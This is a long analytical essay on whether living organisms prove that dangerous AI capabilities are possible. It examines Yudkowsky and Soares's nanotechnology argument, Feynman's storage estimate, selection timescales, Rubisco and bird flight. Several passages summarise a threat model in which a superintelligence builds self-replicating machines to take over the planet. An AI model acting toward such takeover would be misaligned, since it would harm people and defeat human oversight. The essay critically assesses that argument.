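# When biology counts as an existence proof for dangerous AI capabilities

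## What it means for nature to prove something possible

Many forecasts about advanced technology, and about what a very capable AI might do with it, rely on the argument that if an organism already does something, that thing is possible. Evolution found it slowly and without foresight, the argument goes, so an intelligent designer should be able to do it too, and probably better. Writers on AI risk call the organism an *existence proof*, meaning an actual instance showing that something is possible. They have argued this way about nanotechnology, self-replicating machines, persuasion, efficient computing and general intelligence. Before AI, people who wanted to fly made the same kind of argument from birds.

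Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a recent example. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks) would probably wipe out humanity. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online supplement, they address the doubt that even a superhuman AI with a biology lab could build microscopic factories that use sunlight to copy themselves. They reply that such factories already exist. Algae are about a micron wide (a thousandth of a millimetre), run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. They contain ribosomes, machines that assemble proteins from genetic instructions. "Nature provides an existence proof", Yudkowsky and Soares write, and biological structures "only set a lower bound for what's possible", meaning a level of performance known to be reachable.

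The same page goes on to discuss replicators that could black out the sky, and it concludes that a superintelligence with a little lead time could probably find the technology to take over the planet. Taken alone, algae support only the first step of that argument.

### Existence proofs in mathematics and logic

In mathematics, an existence proof shows that some object exists, and it can do so without producing the object. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* gives a standard example, a proof that there are irrational numbers *a* and *b* such that *a* to the power *b* is rational. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, let *a* and *b* both be √2. If it is irrational, let *a* be that number and *b* be √2; then *a* to the power *b* is √2 squared, which is 2. One of the two pairs must work, but the proof doesn't show which. The mathematician Hermann Weyl complained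 that such proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location". A constructive proof does produce an example. Here, *a* can be √2 and *b* the base-2 logarithm of 9, which makes *a* to the power *b* equal to 3.

An alga fits neither pattern very well. Anyone with a microscope can look at one, but it doesn't come with a method that an engineer could follow, as a constructive proof would. Algae grow from older algae, and the first ones evolved through a very long period of natural selection. The conclusion is also different. The mathematician sets out to show that something exists, while the argument from biology starts with an organism that everyone can see exists and concludes that something is *possible*.

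That step follows one of the oldest rules in logic: if P is true, then P is possible (P → ◊P). Dohrn (2023) recounts in *Ab Esse ad Posse Non Valet Consequentia* that eighteenth-century metaphysics textbooks gave the rule its Latin form, *ab esse ad posse valet consequentia* (the inference from being to being possible is valid), and that philosophers have accepted it almost without exception. Dohrn grants that the rule holds for the widest senses of "possible" but suggests that it may fail where the context narrows the possibilities under discussion. One of his precedents is the critic of language Fritz Mauthner, who observed that an airship had until recently been thinkable but so improbable that it seemed almost impossible, and now it was real. Mauthner complained that what people should expect does not follow logically from what is real.

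The narrower senses of possibility are the ones that matter to engineers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) separates physical possibility, or consistency with the laws of nature, from technological possibility (its example is that nobody can get from Rome to New York in under three hours) and from practical possibility, which depends on a particular person's abilities and circumstances. The existence of algae shows that such organisms are physically possible, but not that building one is technologically or practically possible. Algae were abundant in 1950, for example, when no laboratory could have built one.

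The rule also shows only that the thing observed is possible. From "algae copy themselves using sunlight", we can infer only "it is possible that algae copy themselves using sunlight". Extending the conclusion to a machine takes another premise, and the philosopher Sonia Roca-Royes (2017) explains what kind in *Similarity and Possibility*. Her example is an unbroken wooden table in her office, which she knows can break because a twin of it broke. The twin's breaking shows that the twin could break. Objects made in similar ways from the same sort of material are open to similar effects, and her table resembles the twin in those respects, so it can break too. The argument depends almost entirely on the premise about similarity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roca-Royes concedes that she has no full general answer to the question of which similarities are relevant.

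Twin tables are an easy case because they have so much in common. A proposed machine usually has much less in common with the organism, often by design. Its advocates expect it to do better than the organism because it would use stiffer materials, work without water, or follow a plan that evolution could never have reached. Each such difference adds to the promised improvement but also weakens the inference that the machine is possible because the organism exists.

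This problem need not be fatal. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to develop the idea of molecular manufacturing, addressed it in *Molecular engineering* (1981). He pointed out that people accept that a clock could be made from zirconium, though nobody has proved it, because the analogy to existing clocks is close enough. A clock needs rigid parts that hold their shape, and zirconium works as well as brass for that. Whether self-copying depends as little on the material as timekeeping does is a question about chemistry that we can't answer from algae alone.

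### The four claims

Written out, with X standing for whatever the organism does, the argument has four premises:

1. Possibility: physics allows X, because an organism does X.
2. Buildability: designers can make something that does X, by some route and in some stated time.
3. Superiority: a designed version can do X better than the organism, on a stated measure.
4. Danger: an AI could reach the better version soon enough, and with few enough obstacles, to threaten people.

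The organism proves the first. It may offer hints about the others, such as a working part to copy, but each needs its own evidence.

Evidence that something can be built has to show a route to building it. This could be a prototype, a first step that someone has carried out, or a sequence of steps each close to something chemists already do. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that physical possibility does not prove that engineers will succeed, and they remark that a one-kilogram sphere of flawless diamond is easy to describe on paper and harder to synthesise.

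They offer a generalisation from history instead of a route. When a task is concrete, any method is allowed and physics permits the result, people have often found a way eventually, and sceptics who said "never" have tended to be wrong. This argument has some merit, but the record is biased against the sceptics, because a prediction of "never" can be refuted at any time but can never be confirmed. The generalisation also gives no date, so the second claim has to include one.

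Calling a technology "better" than its biological counterpart means little without a measure, because improving one property of a design often worsens another. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement gives some good measures: aircraft carry loads ten thousand times as heavy as the strongest birds can, at more than ten times the speed of the fastest, and transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons. But birds are still better at repairing themselves and reproducing.

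Calling biology a lower bound doesn't tell us how much improvement is possible, because every actual performance is a lower bound, including one already at the physical ceiling. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ATP synthase, the rotary enzyme that makes the cell's chemical fuel, and the other molecular wheels found in nature as incredibly efficient in thermodynamic terms. ATP synthase sets a lower bound on the efficiency of molecular motors, but since no motor can exceed 100 per cent, a redesign has little left to gain on that measure. To learn how much room there is above the organism, someone has to calculate the ceiling or build a machine that does better.

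The danger claim also depends on how quickly an AI could get through the experiments, what materials and equipment it could obtain, and what people would be doing in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares's "best guess" is that advanced nanotechnology is within a superintelligence's reach, because they think the problem mostly requires thinking and the testing need not take long. They also allow that early smarter-than-human AIs might not manage it, and they say their book does not depend on it, since its takeover scenario leaves out any general ability to build with atomic precision. So a reader could reject the second or fourth claim of the nanotechnology argument and still have to answer the book's main case.

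Each uncertain claim in the chain makes the whole argument less likely to hold. Even if someone is certain of the first claim, giving each of the other three a 70% chance, conditional on the ones before, leaves the whole argument with about a one in three chance of being right.

### Choosing the description of X

In practice, the person making the argument chooses how to describe X, which has been treated as fixed so far. The same pond water proves a lot or very little depending on that description.

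| Description of X | Known instance |
|---|---|
| A micron-sized thing that copies itself | Bacteria, algae |
| A micron-sized thing that copies itself using sunlight | Algae |
| A thing that builds proteins to order | The ribosome |
| A thing that builds almost any machine to order | None |
| A diamond thing that copies itself | None |

The wording can move down this table within a paragraph. Yudkowsky and Soares first imagine general-purpose micro-factories that could build "just about any machine out of the available resources", and then reply that machines like that already exist. Their example is the ribosome, which they describe in brackets as universal at least for the building blocks of life. That qualification is accurate, but it changes X. The ribosome builds proteins, some of which help to make other materials such as bone and wood, and this is a much narrower ability than building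 just about any machine.

A separate difficulty is that two capabilities can each be possible without being possible together, just as a tossed coin can land heads or tails but not both. The computer scientist Nick Szabo makes a similar point about self-replication in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*. Bacteria copy themselves, but no bacterium is self-sufficient, since each depends on the food web around it. The simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, and lichens are slow. Szabo suspects a basic trade-off between generality and speed. If he is right, no organism both copies itself quickly and needs nothing from other organisms, so a machine that did both would have no natural precedent.

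Szabo also raises the possibility that no workable diamondoid replicator exists. (In nanotechnology proposals, *diamondoid* means any stiff material held together by a dense network of strong bonds, as diamond is.) Building from a few kinds of atomic-scale part leaves an engineer fewer designs to search, but it also limits design freedom, and the remaining designs might not include one that works. He offers this as a conjecture, but no observation of a bacterium could refute it, because bacteria are not made of diamondoid.

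The absence of diamond bacteria from nature is also poor evidence that they are impossible. Drexler answered that objection in 1981 by pointing out that the same reasoning would imply that neurons carry signals faster than wires, which they don't. Evolution produces only what it can reach in small steps, so a machine missing from nature may still be feasible. For the descriptions in the bottom rows of the table, then, examples from nature don't settle whether the machines are possible, and the case has to rest on chemistry and engineering.

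### From Feynman's lecture to "AGI Ruin"

The physicist Richard Feynman made one of the earliest and most careful uses of the argument. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960), the text of a December 1959 lecture, he asked how small a space could hold all the books in the world. He estimated that there were 24 million volumes, assumed each was as long as a volume of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and arrived at 10¹⁵ bits. He allotted each bit a block of metal five atoms on a side, or 125 atoms, which he rounded to 100. All the books would then fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide (about an eighth of a millimetre), which he called the barest piece of dust the eye can make out.

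He then observed that cells already store information in DNA at about 50 atoms per bit, so his proposal asked for only half the density that living things achieve. He made clear that he was claiming only that such storage was possible: "I will not now discuss how we are going to do it". His cube was made of metals rather than DNA, so the analogy was looser than it looks from the numbers, and part of his allowance of a hundred-odd atoms per bit was there to keep information from being lost as atoms drifted.

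Yudkowsky and Soares compare Feynman's cube with a 2-terabyte microSD card, whose storage element they put at 0.6 millimetres per side, and say he came within a factor of 1,000 of what industry later achieved. By their own figures, the gap is larger. The card holds one fifty-seventh of the bits in about 110 times the volume, so it is about 6,000 times less dense.

The 0.6 millimetres also looks far too small. Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* (2026) describes a flash memory chip with 332 stacked layers and a record density for its type, 37.6 billion bits per square millimetre. At that density, 2 terabytes take up about 470 square millimetres of chip, and a single chip 0.6 millimetres square would hold less than 2 gigabytes.

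Feynman's library would need about 27,000 square millimetres of Kioxia's memory, a sheet some 16 centimetres on a side. Semiconductor Engineering's *Cryogenic Etch* puts the total thickness of the layers at around 30 microns, which gives a volume of roughly 800 cubic millimetres, about 400,000 times that of Feynman's speck. The estimate is rough, because a thinner stack would lower it and counting the silicon underneath would raise it. Each bit takes up the space of tens of millions of atoms, whereas Feynman allowed a hundred. The possibility claim was sound in 1959 and still is, but after 67 years of one of the most heavily funded efforts in the history of engineering, flash memory is still between five and six orders of magnitude short of the density Feynman described.

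In his 1981 paper, Drexler took the argument further, writing that the abilities of enzymes "set only a lower bound" on those of engineered protein systems. This is a fairly modest extrapolation, because it goes beyond what organisms do but stays with the same material. He argued separately that protein machines could build successors made of stronger materials, and he warned against underestimating the time and effort involved.

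One of Drexler's numbers lets us check the second claim. He thought it highly likely that a cube a tenth of a micron wide could hold a bit or carry out a logical operation, which gives 10¹⁵ elements per cubic centimetre. If its layers are 30 microns thick, Kioxia's chip packs in slightly more bits than that, though it only stores them, whereas Drexler's cube would also pass signals to its neighbours. He was roughly right about what physics allows, but manufacturers reached that density by stacking and etching layers of bulk material, the conventional approach whose obstacles his paper had proposed to avoid. This is why the buildability claim has to leave the method open.

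The phrase has a different meaning in Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin" (2022), which lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He uses nanotechnology as his example because of detailed analysis of "physically attainable lower bounds on what should be possible with nanotech". Feynman had observed his bound in living cells, but these bounds come from design calculations for machines that nobody has built. The essay goes on to imagine "diamondoid bacteria" that replicate using sunlight and elements from the air, but unlike ordinary bacteria, nobody has observed these.

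By 2025 both meanings appear together in the supplement to the book, where algae set one lower bound and Drexler's later textbook *Nanosystems* (1992) sets another. The difference matters because a calculated performance can turn out to be physically impossible if the calculation left something out, whereas an observed one cannot. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of how calculated limits can change. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas once estimated how fast replicating machines could consume the biosphere and treated the result as an upper limit, relying on an assumption from *Nanosystems* that a single radiation strike would disable a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares now call that assumption false and regard his estimate as neither an upper nor a lower bound. This doesn't discredit the calculations in *Nanosystems*, which may well be right, but they are engineering arguments and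 should be scrutinized as such.

### The cases

This report applies the four claims to seven cases. The first is flight, because we know the outcome, how long it took people to build a working aircraft, and where aeroplanes still perform worse than birds. The second case covers solar panels, fertiliser, artificial organs and spider silk. All four are attempts to match something that organisms do, and their success has varied, so comparing them helps to show which differences between organisms and machines determine the result.

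The other five are still in dispute, and arguments about AI risk rely on them directly. Cells are the evidence behind proposals for molecular machines. Microbes deserve separate treatment because the ability to copy itself is what would make a small machine a global problem. Predictions of AI persuasion are based on human and animal manipulators. Persuasion requires no exotic materials, and the doubt is mostly about how much more persuasive anything could be. The brain provides two cases. Its energy use can be compared with the physical limits on computing, and its general intelligence is the plainest existence proof of all, where the argument is about dates. In all five cases, the claim that machines could outperform biology depends on how good evolution's designs are for the task in question.

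## Where evolution is a weak designer and where it is a strong one

Mutations, which are errors in copying genes, make offspring slightly different from their parents. When a difference leads to more surviving young, the genes behind it become more common. Over many generations, this process of natural selection builds eyes, wings and enzymes, which biologists call designs for short although nobody planned them. An engineer can hope to beat an organism at tasks where natural selection does badly, but at other tasks it has done so well that an engineer has almost nothing left to gain.

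Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that biology is mostly far from its limits. They point out that after billions of years, no redwood is half as tall as the tallest buildings and no animal has skin half as hard as the hardest known materials. They say this is because a useful mutation needs hundreds of generations to spread, every new design starts as an error in an old one, and selection can rarely make several changes at once. They add that proteins are a poor building material because they hold their shape mostly through weak bonds.

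### How long a useful mutation takes to spread

Population genetics puts numbers on the slowness. Suppose a mutation gives its bearers 3 per cent more children than other members of the species have. Geneticists write this advantage as *s* = 0.03. In a population of *N* individuals, the average time the mutation takes to reach everyone, if it spreads at all, is roughly

T ≈ 2 ln(*N*) / *s* generations,

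where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from compound growth. While the mutation is rare, its copies multiply by about 1 + *s* each generation, so growing from one copy to nearly *N* takes about ln(*N*)/*s* generations. The old version of the gene then dwindles at the same rate, and losing its last copies takes about as long again. For a population of 100,000, ln(*N*) is 11.5 and the total is 768 generations.

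Most such mutations disappear long before that, because their first few bearers happen to leave no children. Let *p* be the chance that the descendants of a single copy survive. The line dies out only if the line of every child dies out. If the number of children follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1 + *s*, then 1 − *p* = e^(−(1+*s*)*p*). For small *s*, *p* is about 2*s*, so a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading.

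The biologist J. B. S. Haldane published this rule in 1927, and later work has supported it. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* simulated adding one mutant to a population of 250,000, 200,000 times for each value of *s*, and the results matched 2*s* as long as *s* was small. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues, 2021) proved a more general version for a broad class of large populations, in which a beneficial mutation's chance of spreading is 2*s* divided by the variance in the number of offspring. In a species where a few lucky individuals produce most of the young, that variance is high and even more good mutations are lost.

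The supplement gives the wrong figure for a population of 1,000,000 with the same 3 per cent advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares print 2,763 generations, but the formula gives 921. The error probably comes from Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, on the site Read the Sequences, which correctly gives 2,763 for a 1 per cent advantage just after two results for 3 per cent.

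The error doesn't damage the argument, but it exaggerates how much a large population contributes to the slowness. A tenfold larger population adds only 20 per cent to the time, because the time depends on the logarithm of *N*, whereas the printed figures imply that it more than triples. The strength of selection matters far more, since a mutation with a third of the advantage takes three times as long.

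Weak selection is also the normal case. The Oxford researchers Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, cite surveys which found that selection pushes most traits in most species only weakly in any direction. They calculate that a mutation worth 0.1 per cent needs 9,200 generations to go from one in 10,000 of the population to half of it, which for humans is about 230,000 years. With a 10 per cent advantage it needs 92 generations. (They describe the mutation as recessive, but the arithmetic fits one that helps anybody with a single copy. A truly recessive mutation would start far more slowly, because hardly anyone would inherit it from both parents.)

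These are estimates. *Logarithmic scaling of selective sweep curves* (Boenkost, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that 2 ln(*sN*)/*s*, which gives somewhat shorter times, is a better approximation when *s* is small. A mutation that survives its risky early generations has usually multiplied faster than average during them, so its steady growth starts from roughly 1/*s* copies instead of one. The paper's model measures time in units that differ from ordinary generations, so its results don't apply directly here. But replacing ln(*N*) with ln(*sN*) shortens the time in the 100,000 example by about 30 per cent, which still leaves hundreds of generations.

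A beneficial mutation can take longer to appear than to spread. Yudkowsky assumes in his essay that one copying error occurs per hundred million DNA letters per generation. At that rate, any particular change appears about once every hundred generations in a population of a million. If each appearance has a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the population, the average wait for one that does is about 1,700 generations.

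Selection works much faster in bacteria than in animals like us. A population of ten billion bacteria produces almost every possible single-letter change to its genome about once a generation. A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage would spread through that population in some 1,500 generations, or about nine weeks at an hour per generation, provided no rival mutation interferes. So selection is slow for large animals and recent traits, but much faster for the basic chemistry that all cells share, which has been under selection in microbes for billions of years. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this when they exempt very ancient features from their complaint that biology looks rushed.

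### Designs that small steps cannot reach

More time does not help evolution if every small change makes things worse. The standard example is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which connects the brain to the voice box. In a giraffe it runs down the neck, loops around the main artery near the heart, and returns to the throat. The supplement gives its length as fifteen feet (about 4.6 metres) and estimates that signals take ten to twenty times longer than they need to. In fish the corresponding nerve went straight to the gills, and it stretched as the necks of later animals grew longer. Rerouting it would have required several genetic changes at once, each useless without the others.

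The vertebrate eye has a similar fault. Its nerve fibres lie in front of the light-sensitive cells, so they have to leave through a hole in the retina, which creates a blind spot. Octopus eyes evolved separately, with the fibres behind the light-sensitive cells, and have no blind spot. Vertebrates can't reach the octopus's layout by gradually adjusting their own.

Changes that work only in combination are hard to evolve. If five genes are useful only together, and each is present in 10 per cent of the population, then one individual in 100,000 has all five. That is too rare for selection to favour the set, however great the benefit. Selection can build a set one gene at a time if each gene is useful once the previous one is common, but this is slow. In an example from Yudkowsky's essay, gene B gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to individuals who also have gene A. While A is still at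 1 per cent, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent and its chance of spreading is one in a thousand, so B is unlikely to spread until A is more common.

Freely rotating wheels seem to have evolved only three times, all at the molecular scale: in ATP synthase, in the bacterial flagellum (the propeller that drives many bacteria), and in the flagellum of the archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. One explanation is that larger wheels would be no use to animals, because animals have no roads and a turning wheel would twist the blood vessels that feed it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that some of the most agile robots have wheels on the ends of their legs, and that a partly built wheel is worthless, so evolution has no path to one. Both explanations are probably right. A robot's wheel needs no blood supply because somebody else made it and will replace it when it wears out. A machine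 that had to grow and repair its own wheels would face part of the same problem as an animal.

The giraffe's nerve and the vertebrate eye are weaker evidence than they seem that evolution leaves a lot of room for improvement. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves remark that most giraffes don't die because of their nerve. People rarely notice their blind spots, because each eye covers the other's gap. The vertebrate eye's arrangement may even help, since it puts the light-sensitive cells right against the tissue that renews their pigment. These faults have lasted partly because fixing them would help so little. They show that evolution gets stuck, but not that it gets stuck far from the best design when survival depends on the result.

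### Where little is left to gain

Biologists have a saying that "evolution is cleverer than you are", which Francis Crick passed on as the second rule of his friend Leslie Orgel, a chemist who studied the origin of life. Evolution has no intelligence, but the rule is meant to remind biologists that when some feature of an organism looks stupid, they should first consider that they may have missed what it does. Selection has acted on far more variants than any laboratory has tested, and under the conditions that matter to the organism.

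Some enzymes support Orgel's claim. An enzyme can't act on a molecule until the molecule drifts into it. In water, this limits catalytic efficiency, which measures an enzyme's performance at low concentrations, to about 10⁸ to 10⁹ litres per mole per second. Triose phosphate isomerase, which rearranges a fragment of sugar when cells break down glucose, reaches the bottom of that range. So does acetylcholinesterase, which clears a signalling chemical from the junctions between nerves and muscles. An engineer who made either enzyme work faster would gain little at low concentrations, because its speed there depends mostly on how often molecules reach it.

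But these two are unusual. Arren Bar-Even and colleagues collected measurements on thousands of enzymes for *The Moderately Efficient Enzyme* (2011) and found a typical efficiency of about 10⁵, at least a thousand times below the ceiling. Enzymes in a cell's central chemistry worked about thirty times faster on average than those that make its more specialised products. We'd expect this if selection improves an enzyme only until another step becomes the bottleneck. A slow enzyme may then be easy to speed up, but the organism would gain little from the change.

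The rotary enzyme ATP synthase comes close to a different limit, converting energy without loss. In 1998 Ryohei Yasuda and colleagues ran its F₁ part in reverse, so that it consumed ATP, and watched it drag a long protein filament around in water. From the drag they calculated a turning force (torque) of about 40 piconewton-nanometres. Each ATP molecule turns the rotor through a third of a circle, so the work done per molecule is 40 × 2π/3, or about 84 piconewton-nanometres. Splitting an ATP molecule under cell conditions releases about 80 to 90 piconewton-nanometres, so within measurement error the motor wastes almost no energy. This efficiency applies to a motor turning slowly against a heavy load, and cells lose much more energy in the steps between food and ATP.

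The eye belongs in this list as well as the previous one. In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne found that people sitting in the dark could see a faint flash when the retina absorbed only 5 to 14 photons. Because these photons landed among some 500 rods (the cells we use in dim light), two of them would hardly ever hit the same rod, so a single rod must be able to respond to a single photon, the least that any detector can respond to. The eye is much less impressive at catching the photons that reach it. For those 5 to 14 to be absorbed, 54 to 148 had to reach its surface, a loss of about nine in ten. Superconducting detectors now catch more than nine in ten, though they work only within a few degrees of absolute zero.

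So the same organ can be at the physical limit on one measure, a factor of ten below it on another, and wired back to front. The best examples are small, very old, and in constant use by cells whose growth or survival depends on them. They are also easy to improve one mutation at a time. The laryngeal nerve, by contrast, is large, and a better route would need several changes at once.

### Rubisco, slow for three billion years

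Some cases are hard to classify as weak or strong design. The best studied is Rubisco, the enzyme that attaches carbon dioxide to a sugar during photosynthesis. Almost all the food on Earth depends on it, yet it is slow. *Rubisco is slow across the tree of life* (De Pins, Malbranke et al., 2025) reports a median of 7 reactions a second at 30°C, compared with about 79 for enzymes in central carbohydrate and energy metabolism. Rubisco also sometimes reacts with oxygen instead of carbon dioxide, and plants spend energy and lose carbon processing the product. They compensate for its slowness by making so much Rubisco that it accounts for 20 to 50 per cent of the soluble protein in their leaves.

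If a better Rubisco were easy to evolve, it should have evolved long ago. A possible explanation is that speed and accuracy conflict. *Cyanobacteria as a Platform for Biofuel Production* recounts a 2006 argument by Guillaume Tcherkez and colleagues that Rubisco may already be the best available compromise, because mutants that were better at distinguishing carbon dioxide from oxygen were always slower. The compromise has also become harder over time. When Rubisco first appeared, about 3.5 billion years ago, the air held over 100,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide and less than one part per million of oxygen. By the eve of industrialisation, it held about 700 molecules of oxygen for every molecule of carbon dioxide.

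De Pins and colleagues looked for an exception. Researchers had measured fewer than 200 of the tens of thousands of known Rubiscos, most of them from plants, so the team screened about 500 more from across the tree of life. No natural version exceeded about 30 reactions a second. A statistical model trained on the results predicted nothing above 26 for any of the roughly 68,000 known sequences. The fastest enzymes came mostly from bacteria that live with little oxygen or that concentrate carbon dioxide around their Rubisco, as the trade-off implies. The team concludes that Rubisco has probably reached "Pareto optimality", a state in which no property can improve without another getting worse.

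That conclusion goes slightly beyond the survey's evidence. The team measured only speed and inferred from where the organisms live that it conflicts with accuracy. A survey of natural enzymes also can't show whether chemistry allows better ones than evolution has found. Cummins, Kannappan and Gready (2018), in *Directions for Optimization of Photosynthetic Carbon Fixation*, had already questioned whether the reaction's chemistry limits Rubisco as much as most researchers believed.

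Recent engineering suggests that evolution left some room to improve Rubisco. In 2025 chemists at MIT raised the efficiency of a bacterial Rubisco by up to 25 per cent through directed evolution, in which researchers make many mutants, keep the best and repeat. McDonald, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning–assisted directed evolution of plant Rubisco*, then did better with the enzyme from tobacco. They used a model trained on protein structures to pick 49 promising positions, made about 400 variants, and put them into *E. coli* engineered to accumulate a poison that only working Rubisco removes. Sixteen per cent of the variants became more common under selection, compared with only 46 of about 500,000 in an earlier search through random mutations.

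Their best variant differed from ordinary tobacco Rubisco by one amino acid. It worked 29 per cent faster, its efficiency in air was 43 per cent higher, and it was no worse at avoiding oxygen. The model had predicted the right position but a different amino acid, which selection didn't favour. The team found the best variant because they tried many alternatives at each position.

Engineers have improved on the tobacco plant's Rubisco, at least in a test tube, but some wild plants already have better versions. The new enzyme has an efficiency of 168 in the team's units, up from 117, while natural Rubiscos from plants with the same type of photosynthesis range from 86 to 251. Adding more mutations didn't help. A version with five of the best changes grew slightly worse than the best version with a single change, and versions with ten or twenty failed altogether.

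McDonald and colleagues also ask why evolution never adopted this beneficial change. They suggest that in a living plant the change might reduce the amount of Rubisco, increase production of a compound that inhibits the enzyme, or leave less of the enzyme active. The enzyme does assemble in leaves, and they predict that their improved variants would raise carbon uptake by 15 to 25 per cent, but nobody has yet grown a stable line of tobacco with the new gene to check. The Hanson Lab, which works on reconstructed ancestors of modern Rubiscos, has however grown tobacco that makes a faster ancestral enzyme at ordinary levels and looks normal.

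Changing the plant's surroundings makes larger gains possible. According to *Not just Rubisco*, a 2026 review, tobacco given a bacterial Rubisco fixed carbon at twice the usual rate in a greenhouse with extra carbon dioxide. The bacterial enzyme is worse at avoiding oxygen, which matters less when carbon dioxide is plentiful, so such plants do poorly without the extra gas. *The fitness landscape of a form II rubisco in a photosynthetic bacterium* describes this drawback as common to these replacements.

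Several decades of work on redesigning Rubisco have produced gains in the tens of per cent, or a factor of two with help. These gains are useful in a crop but tiny compared with those in flight, where aircraft can lift ten thousand times as much as birds. A comparable jump would require abandoning the enzyme for something else, such as solar panels.

### If it is such a good idea, why has it not evolved?

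Bostrom and Sandberg turned this kind of puzzle into a test. They were writing about human enhancement, meaning drugs or genetic changes that would improve healthy people, and wanted to know when to trust the feeling that the natural way is best. For any proposed improvement, they ask why we have not already evolved to be that way, a question they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. If nobody can answer it, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of answer.

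*Changed trade-offs.* Evolution may have struck a sensible balance for conditions that no longer hold. When food was scarce and unreliable, people who craved sugar and fat and stored plenty of energy were more likely to survive a famine. Now that food is plentiful, the same appetite can cause diabetes. Reducing that appetite goes against evolution's design, but people don't have to be cleverer than evolution to do it. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), which updated the argument, conceded that attempts to do this had achieved little, but suggested that a solution might need technology only slightly better than what existed. In the same year, a large trial of semaglutide, a drug that suppresses appetite, reported an average weight loss of about 15 per cent.

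Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and people want other things. Contraceptives are the clearest example. Selection would not favour an ability to turn off fertility at will, so its absence in humans is no reason to suspect that contraception has a hidden flaw. Bostrom and Sandberg compare the inventor of contraceptives to a mediocre mechanic who could never design a car but could turn a BMW into a device for collecting rainwater.

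*Evolutionary restrictions.* Sometimes a trait would have helped our ancestors but evolution couldn't produce it, or couldn't do so in time. Bostrom and Sandberg distinguish three reasons:

- The materials may be out of reach. Bacteria can make microscopic metal crystals but have no way to join them into solid metal, so nobody has a titanium skeleton.
- The path may be blocked. The appendix can become fatally infected, and people might have been better off without one, but a smaller appendix gets infected more easily than a large one. Shrinking it step by step would have killed people along the way.
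- There may not have been enough time. The ability to digest milk as an adult began spreading 5,000 to 10,000 years ago, and only about 35 per cent of adults have it. Everyone else can take a pill containing the enzyme.

They urge caution with this last kind of answer, because evolution often gets the same result by other means. For example, teeth don't need to be diamond if ordinary enamel can be made hard enough. Anyone who appeals to a restriction has to show that it blocks the benefit itself, not only the way an engineer would prefer to provide it.

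Passing the test removes only one reason for doubt. Bostrom and Sandberg suggested that low-dose aspirin could be beneficial because quick clotting mattered more when people were wounded more often. The reasoning is sound, but in 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force advised people aged 60 and over not to start taking aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke, because the bleeding it causes cancels the benefit.

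Failing the test is not conclusive either, and this limitation matters more for arguments about AI. The test assumes that the engineer is much less capable than evolution, which was fair for doctors in 2008. Bostrom and colleagues say in a footnote to the 2021 version that, with more advanced technology, it becomes more reasonable to think we can improve on evolution's designs. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about a superintelligence, so they can fairly reply that the burden of proof shifts. It shifts only partly, because a better designer could reroute the giraffe's nerve but could barely improve the efficiency of ATP synthase.

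The test was made for changes to the human body. With some adjustment it also works for machines that are supposed to outdo an organism, and it gives four questions to put to each of the cases:

1. What does the machine receive from outside (fuel, spare parts, repair, protection) that the organism has to provide for itself?
2. Did the organism's survival depend on the measure by which the machine is supposed to be better?
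3. If evolution would have favoured the improvement, what kept it from happening: materials, a missing path or lack of time?
4. Is the organism already close to a physical limit, or to a trade-off that the machine would face too?

If a machine outperforms an organism by using materials that no organism can make, as with diamond bacteria, biology is no longer an existence proof for it. If it does so because people supply its parts and power, as they supply carbon dioxide to the tobacco in the greenhouse, it may lose its advantage when it has to manage without them. That dependence is acceptable for an aircraft, but not for a self-copying machine that is supposed to spread across the world by itself.

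## Birds and the aeroplane

People who argue from nature cite flight more than any other case, because the argument worked there. The Wright brothers reasoned from birds less than five years before they flew. *In Their Own Words* quotes Orville Wright's testimony that he and his brother Wilbur read a book on ornithology in the spring of 1899 and could find nothing behind a bird's flight "that could not be built on a larger scale and used by man".

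Simon Newcomb, then one of the best-known astronomers in America, published the opposite view two months before they did. In the version he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), he wrote that "the example of the bird does not prove that man can fly". He was right about that, although he was badly wrong about aeroplanes.

### What the inventors took from birds

A bird's wings hold it up and, by flapping, drive it forward. Flapping machines had failed for centuries when George Cayley, an English landowner who studied birds closely, used separate parts for lift and propulsion. His 1799 design has a fixed wing for the first and paddles for the second. Nearly every successful aeroplane since has kept that division. In 1853 one of Cayley's gliders carried a man across a small valley.

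The German engineer Otto Lilienthal took more from birds. He studied storks, measured the force of air on flat and curved plates, and reported in 1889 that an arched surface like a bird's wing lifts much better than a flat one. He then built arched wings and used them to glide down hills. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright (1901) estimated that Lilienthal made about two thousand glides over five years but spent only about five hours in the air. Lilienthal balanced by swinging his body, and he died in 1896 after a fall. Even he still planned to use flapping, with wingtips that would beat to drive his powered machines forward.

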